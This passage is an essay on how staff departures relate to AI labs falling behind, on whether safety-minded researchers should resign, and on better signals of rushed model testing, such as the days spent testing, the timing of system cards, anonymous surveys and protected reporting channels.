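Park and Shaw's 2013 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* combined 110 samples of organisations and found a correlation of −0.15 between staff turnover and performance. Organisations that lost more people did slightly worse, but turnover accounted for only about 2% of the differences between them. The correlation was −0.15 for voluntary departures, −0.17 for workforce cuts and close to zero for individual dismissals. Another meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that year found an average correlation of only −0.03.

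A correlation between departures and decline can't establish which came first. To find out whether losing someone causes a decline, researchers need departures unrelated to how well the organisation was doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) used the sudden mid-career deaths of 112 eminent scientists. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

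Moon and colleagues (2022) studied smartphone factories where many workers waited for their wages before quitting. Phones assembled in the weeks after payday, when the most workers left, were about 10% more likely to fail than those assembled just before it. The extra faults appeared only once the phones were in use. AI labs don't resemble assembly lines, but a lab that loses the people who know its training code could also end up with hidden faults.

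Departures seem to have been both a cause and a result of labs falling behind. Google's engineers were frustrated at being behind before some of them left, so the decline came first. Meta lost most of the researchers named on the first Llama paper long before Llama 4 failed. Axios pointed out that frequent exits interrupt projects and unsettle other employees, so a lab already in trouble can fall further behind when people leave. All of this can happen without the lab shortening a test, and the average effects in the research are too small for anyone to infer a model's quality from the number of people who left.

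### Should worried researchers leave?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He addressed his essay to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. Bengio admitted that he had once played down warnings about AI through "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. People inside the labs may be doing the same when they tell themselves they do more good by staying.

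One objection to resigning is that the labs would lose their most cautious people and keep building. Most of OpenAI's good decisions depended on staff being there to make them. A preparedness manager arranged the fallback for GPT-4o, and someone had to test GPT-6.1 Astra and report that it had failed before OpenAI could cancel it. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until he left in 2024, told colleagues in his farewell message that the company needed employees who cared deeply about its mission. The threat to resign also gives staff some influence, which they lose once they leave.

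Bengio's advice is more persuasive for researchers who improve a model's capabilities than for staff who test its safety. Few researchers have the experience to train a frontier model, so a lab that lost many of them would have to slow down. If its safety testers left, it could probably release the same models with less scrutiny. But staff who stay as a check on management should be able to name decisions they have changed. If they can't, they may be improving the lab's reputation without making it safer.

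### Better signals than resignations

The number of days spent on testing is more direct evidence of a rush than resignations are. The most useful count starts when testers receive a version close to the final one and ends at the launch. By that count, SecureBio had 22 days for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the count falls from one model to the next with the same tester and the same kind of access, the drop is a warning that needs an explanation. METR's comparison of o3 with o1 was useful for this reason. Automation and early checkpoints can distort the count, so labs should also report how many people worked on the tests and which version they tested.

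A late system card is even easier to spot, since the release dates of the model and the card are both public. Under SB 53, a law California passed in 2025, developers have to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. The developer may have finished the tests on time and only published the card late, as was possibly the case with Grok 4, so outsiders should treat a late card as a reason to ask when the tests took place.

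Surveys could reach the people who stay. An outside body might ask, "In the past three months, did you leave a safety test unfinished to meet a date?" Fear of exposure would discourage honest answers, but survey researchers have had a way round this since the 1960s. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no single "yes" is an admission. If 120 of 200 employees answer "yes", about 100 of them do so because of the coin. The other 20 are among the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 20%. The coin adds a lot of noise, and with 200 people the true share could easily be anywhere between 6% and 34%. Repeating the survey every few months would still reveal a large change.

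Protected reporting can provide the detail that surveys lack. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the authorities, and requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel. OpenAI had already created a hotline by June 2024. However, a hotline run by the employer is of limited use to someone who fears the employer, and a single dropped test might not be a serious enough danger for the law to cover.

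American aviation has had a reporting system to address a similar problem since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which neither employs them nor enforces the rules, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI labs could take reports of dropped tests from current employees, in some cases early enough for the lab to run the test before the launch.
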